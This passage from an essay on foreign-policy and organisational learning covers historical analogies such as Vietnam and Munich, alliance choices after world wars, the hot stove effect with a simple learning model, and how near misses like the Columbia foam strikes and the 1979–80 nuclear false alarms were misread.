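Khong's main case is the American decision to fight in Vietnam. On 21 July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers to discuss sending 100,000 troops. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against it, and three other advisers attacked his arguments. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, then asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" In Khong's notation, Western inaction (X) at Munich (A) had led to a world war (Y), so Lodge expected inaction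 (X) in Vietnam (B) to lead to one as well.

Khong argues that officials use analogies to define a situation, judge what is at stake, find a possible policy, and estimate that policy's chance of success, its morality and its dangers. Officials who compared Vietnam to Korea saw an invasion from the communist north instead of a civil war, and thought the stakes were high. The comparison also suggested that sending troops would work and would be morally right. But China had entered the Korean War when American troops advanced too far north, so the comparison also suggested a danger of Chinese intervention. Khong thinks this helps explain why Johnson increased the force gradually instead of attacking North Vietnam with full force.

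Ball preferred a comparison with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in northern Vietnam in 1954, which was closer in place and time and turned out to be the better guide. Three weeks before the meeting, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had sent Johnson a memorandum arguing that the French case was different. Officials do not seem to have examined the Korean comparison nearly as critically.

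People may not always know that an analogy has influenced them. In a study published in 1981, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave Stanford students an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democracy. Some read a version with incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read one with reminders of Vietnam, including refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after President Johnson's secretary of state. The first group recommended a more forceful American response, yet the two groups gave similar answers when Gilovich asked how closely the crisis resembled each war.

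### Whether countries followed their own experience

Khong studied one government closely, while Reiter (1994) ran a broader test in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*. He examined whether small powers in the twentieth century chose alliance or neutrality according to how their previous choice had worked in the most recent world war. If they did, a neutral country that had been invaded would seek a powerful ally, and one that had escaped invasion would stay neutral. He compared this prediction with balance-of-threat theory, which holds that countries form alliances in response to the dangers they currently face.

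Several European countries show the pattern:

| Country | First World War | Policy between the wars | Second World War | Policy in 1949 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belgium | Neutral, invaded | Allied with France in 1920, returned to neutrality in 1936 | Neutral, invaded | Joined NATO |
| Netherlands | Neutral, not invaded | Neutral | Neutral, invaded | Joined NATO |
| Norway | Neutral, not invaded | Neutral | Neutral, invaded | Joined NATO |
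| Sweden | Neutral, not invaded | Neutral | Neutral, not invaded | Neutral |
| Switzerland | Neutral, not invaded | Neutral | Neutral, not invaded | Neutral |

Across his whole sample, Reiter found that a country's experience in the previous world war explained its later choice very well. The level of threat had only a marginal effect, possibly in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. The publisher's summary of his later book, *Crucible of Beliefs*, says that leaders ignore the level of threat. That is too strong, because in the article, adding measures of threat and other factors improved on the predictions from experience alone.

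Reiter counts Belgium's return to neutrality in 1936 as a failure for his theory and attributes it mainly to domestic politics. Sweden does not fit the theory well either. It had escaped both world wars, but it applied to join NATO in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, responding to a present threat and to another country's misfortune.

The Dutch case best shows how heavily countries weigh their own experience. The Dutch watched Germany invade neutral Belgium in 1914, but they trusted neutrality until Germany invaded them too. Reiter points out that a country would get a less biased picture by studying all the small powers, provided their situations were similar enough. They may not be, because an invasion can reveal something specific to the country invaded. Norway learned in 1940 that its coast was valuable enough for Germany to seize, and Switzerland's peace was not evidence to the contrary.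 Norway was therefore not necessarily overcorrecting when it followed its own experience.

Evidence is weak for the popular explanation that such events are influential because they are vivid. Reiter cites several reviews and experiments that failed to find vivid information more persuasive. Jervis's emphasis on first-hand experience has somewhat better support, since some studies found that it affects behaviour more than hearing about other people's experiences.

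### Learning or justification?

The main objection to all this, which Levy discusses, is that leaders may choose a policy first and then look for a lesson to support it. If so, they used the lesson to argue for the policy, and it doesn't explain why they acted.

The American debate about Afghanistan in 2009 shows why the objection is serious. *Thinking about History and Foreign Policy* (Brands and Suri, 2016) reports that both sides relied on history. Military leaders who wanted more troops liked Lewis Sorley's book about Vietnam, which they took to show that the army could master counter-insurgency given enough time and support. Some of their opponents in the White House were reading another book about Vietnam, which described how Johnson's advisers had led him into the war. An article in War on the Rocks argues that supporters of counter-insurgency also chose their cases selectively. They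 drew confidence from the improvement in Iraq after 2007 but overlooked how much it had depended on Sunni communities turning against al-Qaeda.

People who read selectively may still have learned something from experience. An officer, for example, may have looked for books in favour of counter-insurgency because of what he had seen in Iraq. A justification can also become a lesson later, because people often come to believe the reasons they give, and their successors may know only those reasons.

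Some evidence can still help separate lessons that guided a decision from those that only justified it. A lesson is more likely to have guided a leader who stated it before the decision arose and used it in private as well as in public. It should also explain why the leader chose a particular option, because almost any argument for war can justify war in general. The strongest sign is a leader who goes against his own earlier preference, as General McNair did after the Knollwood exercise. If lessons guide decisions, people with similar interests but different experiences should also reach different decisions.

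Khong meets several of these tests. He compared public statements with private documents and interviewed many of the officials, and his explanation covers both Johnson's decision to fight and his choice of a limited war. But even in private, Lodge was trying to persuade the president, and he could have picked Munich because it was his most powerful argument. The interviews took place some twenty years later, when the officials had reputations to protect. An existing determination to resist communism might also have led officials to prefer both the war and the Korean comparison. Khong's evidence makes it likely that Korea influenced how the United States fought, but less certain that the United States would have stayed out without it.

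Reiter avoids the problem of insincere arguments by examining what countries did, and he can compare their later choices because their wartime experiences differed. But he cannot observe beliefs this way. A war can change which parties hold power or how exposed a country's borders are, and either change could lead to an alliance without anyone learning a lesson. Still, a leader who only wanted to justify a policy could have found a suitable precedent in any country's history. It would be a strange coincidence if the policies leaders already wanted so often matched their own country's experience in the last war.

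### From laboratories to heads of government

Most of the experiments above used students. Baron and Hershey recruited theirs on a campus or in a class, and students also completed Gilovich's crisis exercise and made the choices about gains and losses. But Aiyer and colleagues also found outcome bias in a sample of online workers whose average age was 39. Doctors show it too, though more senior doctors show it less. The small-sample error also appeared among professionals who should have known to avoid it.

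In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with ordinary citizens. Whether a choice was worded in terms of gains or losses strongly affected the politicians' willingness to take risks. They were also more inclined than the citizens to continue with a failing course after investing in it. Holding office therefore does not seem to protect people from these errors, but the second finding suggests that politicians would more often persist after a costly operation than abandon it.

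Heads of government work under different conditions from these participants. They have advisers and intelligence reports, which could correct a hasty conclusion, but advisers may tell them what they want to hear. They also seldom know the odds, so they have more reason to judge a decision by its outcome than Baron and Hershey's students, who were told the odds.

The largest difference is that leaders often judge operations they approved themselves. Baron and Hershey did not test how people judge their own decisions. Based on other research, they suspected that people become smug after their own successes and blame themselves for bad luck. A leader whose position depends on the verdict can instead blame the commander, the plan or the capability.

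## Why is a capability that was wrongly dropped seldom tried again?

A leader who blames a capability for a loss and stops using it gets no further results that might show the blame was misplaced, but one who overrates a capability keeps using it and learns of the mistake from the results. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this difference the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot one again, or on a cold one.

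The effect can happen to anyone who repeats what seems to work and avoids what doesn't, which is usually sensible. It doesn't require faulty reasoning or the fear that Twain's cat may feel. Denrell and March offered it as another explanation for behaviour that people attribute to a cautious temperament or culture. They found that this kind of learning works particularly against risky and new options. A risky option is more likely to have a bad start by chance, and a new one may perform poorly until people have practised it.

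### A simple model

The model needs a rule for changing a belief and a rule for stopping. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, writes the first as:

zₜ₊₁ = (1 − b)zₜ + bxₜ

Here zₜ is what the leader believes the capability is worth before using it for the t-th time, xₜ is the result of that use, and zₜ₊₁ is the new belief. The weight b, between 0 and 1, is how much the latest result counts. If b is 1, the new belief equals the latest result. If b is 0.2, the new belief is 80% old belief and 20% latest result.

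The leader stops using the capability when zₜ₊₁ < c, where zₜ₊₁ is the leader's belief about the capability's value and c is the value of the best alternative. After that, there are no new results to change the belief.

Suppose a capability is worth 1 point per use on average, and the alternative is worth 0. The results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, so about two thirds of them fall between −3 and 5. The capability is worth keeping, but each use has about a 40% chance of giving a negative result. A leader who drops it after one negative result therefore has the same chance of wrongly dropping it after the first use.

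Averaging several results before deciding makes the mistake less likely. The average of n results has a standard deviation of 4/√n, so it is negative with probability Φ(−√n/4), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Results averaged before deciding | Chance of dropping the good capability |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 16 | 16% |
| 64 | 2% |

These figures are for a leader who commits to all n uses in advance. A leader who reconsiders after every use and looks only at the latest result has many more chances to make the wrong decision, and is 92% likely to drop the capability by the fifth use.

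If 100 leaders each try the capability once and take the result as their estimate of its value, their estimates average 1, which is correct. About 40 of them get a negative result and stop using it, believing on average that it is worth −2.9. The other 60 believe on average that it is worth 3.6. If those 60 go on to use it many times, their estimates fall to about 1, but the 40 who stopped still average −2.9. The average across all 100 therefore falls from 1 to about −0.5, although nobody made an arithmetic error and every later result was fair.

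By contrast, when a bad capability starts well, the leader keeps using it and eventually finds out that it is bad. If its average value is −1, with the same spread, the first result is positive 40% of the time, and the leader carries on. But the average of the next 16 results has only a 16% chance of being positive, and the average of the next 64 has only a 2% chance. The leader loses about a point per use before finding out, which may add up to a large loss.

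### Careful learners make the mistake too

A clever leader would sometimes see the problem and try again. Suppose the leader knows only that the capability is worth either 1 or −1 per use, with equal chances, and the first result is −3. The chance that it is worth 1 falls only to 41%. Sixteen further trials would lose about 3 points on average, because the capability is now slightly more likely to be bad. If the leader then keeps it only when the evidence favours it, the average gain is about 0.25 points each later time it is needed. The trials are worthwhile if the leader expects to need the capability at least 12 more times after they end.

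A hospital that expects to perform an operation hundreds of times should usually try it again after a failure, because it will have many chances to use what it learns. A commander who expects only two more chances to launch a large airborne assault in the whole war would have little use for the lesson, so he is right not to risk another one to find out whether it works, even though he might be giving up something valuable.

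Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) proves a more general version of this point. Even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk and follows the best possible learning policy may come to prefer a sure payoff to an uncertain one with the same average. The proof assumes the uncertain payoffs are spread symmetrically around that average.

The result can reverse if the uncertain option usually brings a small gain and occasionally a very large loss. Most people who try such an option do well at first, so they can learn to take too much risk. Many hazardous technologies are like this, and before the first disaster people are more likely to overuse them than to underuse them.

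Knowing about the bias does not remove it either. Le Mens and Denrell, in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011), showed that people can form biased judgements even when they process their information perfectly and know how they got it. This result applies when people care about the payoffs of their choices as well as what they learn from them, as a wartime leader does.

Organisations often use a capability less instead of dropping it entirely, as Germany did with its small parachute drops after Crete. Denrell extended the theory to this case. In his example, the capability's results have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each learner takes two results, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Across learners, the final average has a mean of −0.14, and about 59% of learners end with a negative average.

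This happens because a larger second sample dilutes the first one more. If the first two results average 1, the ten that follow pull the expected final average down to 1/6. If they average −1, the single result that follows raises it only to −2/3. For the capability in the earlier example, worth 1 with a standard deviation of 4, the same policy would produce an average estimate of about 0.47.

This bias occurs with any distribution of payoffs, as long as learners always collect at least one more result and collect more when their first results were better. Unlike the bias from stopping completely, it fades as results accumulate, though this could take decades for a rarely used capability.

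Denrell also considered learners who use Bayes' rule, which gives less weight to small samples. They start with accurate knowledge of how capabilities vary, and their beliefs are correct on average. But if they sample more after a good start, and both the payoffs and the differences between capabilities are normally distributed, most of them still end up believing that their capability is worse than average. In his simulations the share was 53% when results varied little and 58% when they varied more. The pessimists have seen less evidence than the optimists, so their beliefs are milder and they are less sure of them. An organisation loses that doubt if its doctrine records the decision to stop but not how little evidence there was for it.

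### Do people behave this way?

The experimental evidence is mixed. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, had 42 students in Kyoto choose between two unmarked buttons 400 times. One always paid 3 points. The other paid 4 points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.2. The students saw only the result of the button they pressed, and they pressed the better one 48% of the time. Three of them tried it exactly once, which is what the model predicts after a first press that paid nothing. However, two others never tried it, so a bad result from that button cannot explain why they avoided it.

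Earlier experiments with the same payoffs had found that people chose the better button 63% of the time, so the researchers who ran them thought the hot stove effect was weak. People also tend to neglect rare outcomes, which here would lead them to overlook the occasional zero and favour the better button. Fujikawa thinks this tendency and the hot stove effect roughly cancelled out in his sample. That is plausible, but he did not run a version that would have separated the two by showing students what the other button would have paid.

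Biele, Erev and Ert (2009), in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, found evidence against the hot stove effect. The typical participant in their two experiments, where the odds shifted over time, did not learn to avoid risk. Participants were more likely to repeat a risky choice after losing than to take one after a safe choice. This inertia would make leaders less likely to drop a capability after one loss, but also slow to return to it once they had switched to something safer.

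The effect may depend on whether people are trying to gain something or avoid harm. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, asked people to draw balls from two bags with identical contents. Before choosing for themselves, participants saw 12 draws from one bag and four from the other, which the researchers expected to create a false impression that one bag was better. That impression did not last when the balls could win participants money, but it showed signs of lasting, in both their choices and their estimates of the odds, when the balls could lose them money. Leaders who have just suffered heavy casualties are mainly trying to avoid harm, so the experiment with losses is closer to their situation, though the sums were tiny.

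There is less evidence from people with real authority. Denrell's summary of the research, *Hot Stove Effect*, cites a 2016 study by Dittmar and Duchin of chief executives and finance chiefs. Those who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. The hot stove effect would explain this, but the managers may instead have learned a correct lesson about debt, or cautious firms may have hired cautious managers.

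### How leaders can get new evidence

If the trouble is that evidence stops, leaders need a way to get more without repeating the original loss. One way is to learn more slowly, which in the model means a smaller b. With b at 0.2 and a correct starting belief of 1, a leader would drop the good capability after its first use only if the result were below −4, which has an 11% chance. *Cautious Exploitation*, a simulation study of how organisations search for better methods, found that changing beliefs slowly worked well when results were noisy, provided the organisation otherwise stuck with whatever it currently thought best. Somewhat faster learning worked better when the value of the options changed over time.

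But slow learners also take longer to abandon a bad capability, as Denrell and March warned. A leader with b at 0.2 who wrongly believes that a capability worth −1 is worth 1 would need four uses, on average results, before the belief fell below zero. Four more battles like Crete would mean heavy losses.

Small trials make it less risky to test a capability again. If an operation a quarter of the size brings a quarter of the gains and losses, its average value is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 1. One small trial is as likely to mislead as one full-sized trial, but 16 small trials put no more at stake than four full-sized ones and cut the chance of a mistake from 31% to 16%. Leaders should fix the number of trials beforehand, because otherwise they may stop after the first failure.

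This remedy's weakness is that small operations may not behave like large ones. Germany's drops on Leros and Elba were little evidence of whether a division could survive a landing among prepared defenders. The Knollwood exercise instead tested a full-size operation without an enemy.

Leaders can also watch rivals who kept the capability. In the model, this supplies the missing results, called forgone payoffs. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* predicts that people who see forgone payoffs will take more risks, which is consistent with experiments. German commanders could observe Allied parachute drops from late 1942, and the RAF could see what happened to American bombers that flew by day with escorts. But a rival's results are a good guide only if the rival has similar resources, and Germany had far fewer transport aircraft than the Allies.

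Learning from others also fails if they have all stopped. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a collective version of the hot stove effect, in which a group's shared opinion goes wrong in the same way an individual's does. For example, customers avoid a product with bad early online reviews, so they never write the better reviews that might correct the early ones. If every hospital drops a procedure after the same widely reported death, none will have later cases for the others to study.

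Denrell points out that friends and bosses sometimes make people try things they would otherwise have avoided. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, cites research on the London Underground that found benefits from "forced experimentation" after a strike made commuters try other routes. General McNair's order to test the airborne division had a similar effect on officers who had already made up their minds, including McNair himself.

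Setting a date for review is the easiest remedy, but the weakest by itself. The belief z does not change without a new x, so a committee that meets after two years and rereads the original report will probably reach the original conclusion. The date is useful if someone is assigned to bring new evidence, such as a trial, a rival's experience or a change in equipment. Holding the review before the skills are gone also helps. The model treats the capability's value as fixed, but an unused capability usually deteriorates, and a first attempt by people out of practice may fail and seem to confirm that dropping it was right.

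All of this assumes that the organisation can survive another failed trial. In the example, results follow a normal distribution and no result, however bad, prevents the next attempt, so a leader can always try again and average over more results. Where one more failure could destroy the organisation, a full-scale attempt is a poor way to correct a belief, even one that is probably too pessimistic. Leaders then have to rely on exercises, simulations and other people's results.

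## Why do near misses often make people feel safer?

People often take the harmless ending of a near miss as a sign that they are safe, even though near misses can provide evidence about a dangerous capability without another loss. In experiments, students and experts judged near misses much like successes and then took more risks. They were more careful when someone pointed out how close the disaster had come. NASA and American airlines made similar mistakes. American nuclear commanders kept their missile warning system after serious false alarms, but stopped flying armed bombers around the clock after two crashes. By then missiles had made those flights much less useful, so the crashes only partly explain the decision.

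### Judging a near miss by its ending

Dillon and Tinsley first asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional manager of an uncrewed space mission. The manager, who was short of time, skipped a review and did not investigate a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three endings. In the success, nothing went wrong. In the near miss, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the sun happened to be in a position that let the spacecraft keep sending data. In the failure, the sun was in the wrong position and the mission ended.

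Participants gave the lucky manager about the same ratings as the successful one, and rated both significantly better than the manager whose mission failed. This is outcome bias, and it is harder to defend here than in the heart operation experiment. The near miss and the failure differed only in the position of the sun, and both showed the flaw was real. A fair judge would have rated those two managers alike, and perhaps a little below the manager whose flaw never caused trouble.

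The second set of experiments tested whether near misses change what people do. Students operated a simulated Mars rover, entering each day's operations, and could look up estimates of wheel damage. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures, but only one group read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

They did so because the risk felt smaller, although they did not necessarily think a failure was less likely. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish felt risk from statistical risk, the calculated chance of failure. They suggest that felt risk comes from quick associations and statistical risk from following rules. For example, a driver who has often texted at the wheel without crashing may still quote the official accident rate but no longer find it alarming.

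Another explanation is that the participants reasoned correctly. If a rover has survived several storms, perhaps storms are less dangerous than the engineers thought. Dillon and Tinsley considered this and found that it fit poorly, because people took more risk without clearly lowering their estimate of the odds of failure. This is good evidence against the explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because participants who have just read a failure rate may repeat it when asked, even if they privately doubt it.

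Experts also misread near misses. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) examines how people prepare for storms. *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* (Newswise) reports that members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters who had experienced a near miss chose less insurance, or in some cases none, and were less willing to evacuate. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes outcome bias among pilots, who have more at stake in their own judgement. They interpreted the decisions behind a close call much like those behind a flight that went well.

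*On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* (Wu, van Dijk and colleagues, 2017) suggests why a narrow escape can be pleasant. In the first experiment, 51 Cambridge students bet on a computerised wheel of fortune, and a second experiment involved 104 people. Sometimes the spinner stopped on a blank segment, 1.8 degrees from one that would have cost the player several times the bet. Players felt luckier after these near-losses, although they had won nothing. They seem to have compared the result with the loss they had escaped. The wheel was fair, so a near-loss carried no information about the next spin. A near miss with a real machine can carry information that people need, and the same relief can distract them from it.

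### Disaster avoided, or disaster that almost happened

The same near miss can also alarm people. Suppose a hurricane passes through a town and a falling tree crushes an empty car. One resident may notice that nobody was hurt, while another may notice that the owner had got out ten minutes earlier.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this difference in three settings: a household deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, a planned Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and an oil rig in the path of a storm. Participants varied in their expertise with such hazards. They underestimated the danger and made riskier decisions when they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but were more willing to protect themselves when they saw it as one that almost happened.

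Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the reassuring kind a "resilient" near miss and the alarming kind a "vulnerable" one. The labels describe how people interpret an event more than the event itself. She reports that people who learn of a vulnerable near miss take more precautions than people who learn of a resilient one. It is less clear whether they take more than people who have heard of no near miss. Stressing how close the disaster came may mostly cancel the false reassurance, in which case near misses would do little to persuade people to be more careful than they already were.

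Most of these results come from invented situations, and evidence from real hazards is more mixed. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after many people there had evacuated, and Hurricane Fran threatened the state later that summer. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who found that the unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on what people did before Fran. Perhaps residents had learned to treat each storm separately. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of farm safety among Irish agricultural students, cites research in which farmers became more cautious after a near miss, and other research in which they thought a severe injury less likely and felt more in control. It also cites some evidence that the extra caution fades.

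### How much one near miss should change a belief

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is unsafe. In an unsafe system, 10% of operations end in a near miss and 1% in harm. In a safe one, 1% end in a near miss and 0.1% in harm.

Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would be unsafe. In their next operation, 20 of the unsafe systems (10% of 200) and 8 of the safe ones (1% of 800) would have a near miss. If the manager's system has a near miss, it is one of these 28, so the chance that it is unsafe rises from 20% to about 71% (20 of 28).

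Now suppose the operator records only that the operation caused no harm. That is true of 198 of the 200 unsafe systems (99%) and about 799 of the 800 safe ones (99.9%). The chance that the system is unsafe is then 198 out of about 997, or just under 20%. It was 20% before the operation, so the manager has learned almost nothing from an event that should have been alarming.

| What the manager learns about one operation | Chance if unsafe | Chance if safe | Belief afterwards that the system is unsafe |
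| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It caused harm | 1% | 0.1% | 71% |
| It was a near miss | 10% | 1% | 71% |
| Nothing unusual happened | 89% | 98.9% | 18% |
| It caused no harm | 99% | 99.9% | Just under 20% |

In this example, a near miss is exactly as strong a warning as a disaster, because both are ten times as likely in an unsafe system as in a safe one. Near misses also happen ten times as often as disasters, so a manager who watches for them will usually discover the danger sooner and without loss of life.

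The mistake grows when someone summarises a long record. After 100 operations without harm, the manager should lower the estimated probability that the system is unsafe to about 9%. A manager who also knows that ten of those operations were near misses should conclude that the system is almost certainly unsafe. Two honest people can reach opposite conclusions from the same 100 operations if one sees only the number of injuries.

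The answer depends heavily on how much more common near misses are in unsafe systems. If they are three times as common instead of ten, one near miss raises the belief that the system is unsafe only to 43%. If they are equally common in safe and unsafe systems, a near miss should not change the belief. Recorded rates could be equal if well-run organisations record more of their near misses than careless ones do. A manager rarely knows the true ratio and has to estimate it from similar systems.

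Near misses also vary in how close they came to becoming accidents. The paper *The fair reward problem* (2019) describes a way to rank events in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Analysts estimate the chance that an event, once it had begun, would have become an accident, and the higher that chance, the closer the near miss. A fault that ended harmlessly only because of the weather would rank higher than one with two working safeguards remaining.

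### The foam strikes before Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank, hit the left wing and made a hole in the heat shield. When Columbia returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing, the shuttle broke apart and all seven astronauts died.

Foam had been coming off the tank since the first shuttle flight in 1981, although the original specifications did not allow any debris to hit the shuttle. The official investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Crews repaired the damaged heat tiles after each flight, and managers came to regard foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the shuttle Atlantis's rocket boosters during launch. Managers did not classify this as a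 problem they had to resolve before the next flight. While Columbia was in orbit, managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing.

The managers had some reason to feel reassured. Suppose they had initially thought it equally likely that lost foam would destroy a shuttle one time in 10 or one time in 1,000. After 60 harmless cases, the chance that the one-in-10 rate was right would be only about 0.2%. But most of those pieces were small. Investigators knew of only six earlier missions that had lost foam from the part of the tank that doomed Columbia. If the managers had counted only those six, the chance that the one-in-10 rate was right would still have been about 35%. Their reassurance therefore depended on treating dozens of small pieces as evidence about a large one.

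Psychology was probably not the only cause, because NASA was also trying to meet a deadline for building the International Space Station, and a foam investigation would have delayed construction. Hayadan's *What your company can learn from NASA tragedies* mentions the failure to treat the foam as a near-catastrophe, but also says that cost and schedule took priority over safety. According to Harvard Medical School's *Safety First*, the Harvard management professor Amy Edmondson uses Columbia to teach leaders about "ambiguous risks". The term fits because nobody knew how much damage foam could do to the wing's edge, which was also a good reason to investigate.

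Later research at NASA supports the idea that pressure affects what people recognise as a near miss. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports a study by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University and colleagues, in which people at NASA recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised a project's significance, and when they emphasised safety over other goals such as efficiency. If the effect is causal, a manager who talks only about the schedule will hear of fewer near misses and may conclude that the project is going well.

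### Which near misses airlines learned from

Airlines have an unusually good record of learning from accidents, and they collect large amounts of data on smaller events. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used American data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether airlines also learned from near misses. Its statistical model, designed for counts of rare events, compares each airline with itself over time, so permanent differences between large and small airlines could not produce the result.

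Airlines improved after accidents, both their own and other airlines', and after near misses that carried an obvious sign of danger, but not after near misses that seemed harmless. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) gives fire on board and ice on the wings as examples of obvious danger, since both had caused accidents before. Airlines tended to overlook near misses such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should be standing still.

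This matches the laboratory distinction between vulnerable and resilient near misses, because a history of accidents makes the danger easy to see. But an airline cannot investigate everything. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, as Georgetown University quotes it, includes any occurrence other than an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation". That covers so many events that it is sensible to concentrate on the kinds that have killed people before. Some of the others may also have been as harmless as they looked, leaving little to learn.

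Madsen thinks airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does. But in The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), he worries that they look for the causes of past accidents and neglect risks that have not yet caused one. Foam striking the space shuttle was such a risk until it led to the loss of Columbia in 2003.

### The nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980

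On 9 November 1979, data from an exercise entered the live American warning system, and screens at command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Commanders alerted missile crews. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the radar and satellite data and found no sign of an attack.

On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. The same thing happened three days later. Technicians traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip, which had been putting random figures into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

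Each false alarm could be taken as evidence that the system worked or that it was dangerous. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated for the Senate, concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had recognised the machines' error. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the 1979 alarm was extremely dangerous. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained privately that such alerts were not rare and that officials were complacent about them.

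The senators had a point, because the warning system, unlike the rover or the lucky spacecraft, had a safeguard that worked. Officers compared the screens with independent sensors. But they might not always have time to do so, and a false alarm could come during a real crisis. If the 1979 alarm had come during a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis, the officers might have been more likely to believe it.

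The Air Force corrected the specific faults. It built a separate centre for testing, so exercises would no longer run on the live system, and added checks to catch corrupted messages. The United States kept the warning system and the option of launching its missiles before incoming warheads landed.

### Palomares, Thule and the end of airborne alert

The United States responded very differently to two accidents with nuclear bombers. From the early 1960s its air force kept about a dozen B-52s in the air at all times, armed with hydrogen bombs, so that a surprise attack on their bases could not destroy them all. On 17 January 1966 one of these B-52s collided with a refuelling aircraft above the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven of the eleven airmen. Three of the B-52's four bombs fell on land. The conventional explosives in two of those three went off and scattered plutonium over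 farmland, but there was no nuclear explosion. The fourth bomb fell in the sea, and the navy took about 80 days to recover it.

The United States then cut the number of bombers on airborne alert to four a day. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in one of them near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. The crew bailed out, one member died, and the bomber crashed on the sea ice, where the explosives in its bombs again spread plutonium. Within days the government ordered nuclear weapons off the alert flights, and the programme ended that year.

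These crashes were survivable losses as well as near misses. People died and governments had to clean up plutonium, so nobody could record the events as "no harm". Both crashes also happened on allied territory. Spain objected to further nuclear-armed flights over its land, and Danish policy did not allow nuclear weapons in Greenland. The false alarms, by contrast, left no damage and troubled the public only briefly.

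The political scientist Scott Sagan later pointed out another danger at Thule. The bomber was there to watch the base's missile warning radar, so that if the radar went silent, commanders would know whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. If the bomber had crashed into the radar station, they might have lost contact with both at once and suspected a Soviet attack, which was the kind of mistake the flight was meant to prevent.

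A rival explanation is that the flights ended because of their cost and the growth of the missile force. In 1966 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, proposed cancelling them, arguing that missiles had made them redundant, that the warning radars now worked and that cancellation would save about $123 million a year. The military chiefs objected, and the compromise was four flights a day. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles in silos and more than 600 on submarines, so an enemy could no longer hope to disarm it by destroying bombers on the ground.

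An earlier crash helps separate these causes. In January 1961 a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. The accident arguably came closer to catastrophe than Palomares or Thule, yet the flights continued for seven years. At the time the United States had only a few dozen long-range missiles. The crash also happened on American soil, and officials assured the public that there had been no danger.

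A frightening crash was therefore not enough to end airborne alert while commanders thought they needed it. The missiles and the savings were not quite enough either, since the military chiefs had kept some flights going despite both. The speed of the decision after Thule suggests the crash there overcame their resistance. Without that crash, McNamara's successors would probably have ended the flights anyway, but perhaps years later.

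The United States gave up less than it seemed to when it ended the routine flights, because it kept armed bombers ready on the ground until 1991. In October 1969, President Richard Nixon even secretly sent some into the air again for a few days to pressure the Soviet Union over Vietnam. Ending the routine flights was still a reasonable response to the evidence, since by 1968 they added little protection and each one carried some risk of another crash like the one at Thule.

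Missile warning had no such substitute in 1980, because a country that gave it up would have been less able to tell a false alarm from an attack. The option of launching missiles in response to a warning was the closer equivalent to airborne alert. Submarines at sea could survive a first strike, which gave the United States a reason to consider dropping that option. But its leaders faced much less pressure to drop it, because the false alarms had killed no one and contaminated no ally's territory.

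## When does a lesson follow the evidence, and when does it overcorrect?

A decision to give up a capability follows the evidence when the capability itself was at fault and doing without it would cause less harm than keeping it. A single event rarely shows what was at fault, and leaders often do not estimate the harm of doing without the capability. Six questions help to judge whether a lesson overcorrects. One answer can outweigh the other five, so the answers do not add up to a score. The questions apply equally to a decision to carry on. How much evidence leaders need before they stop also depends on how bad the next loss could be.

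### Was the cause the capability or its use?

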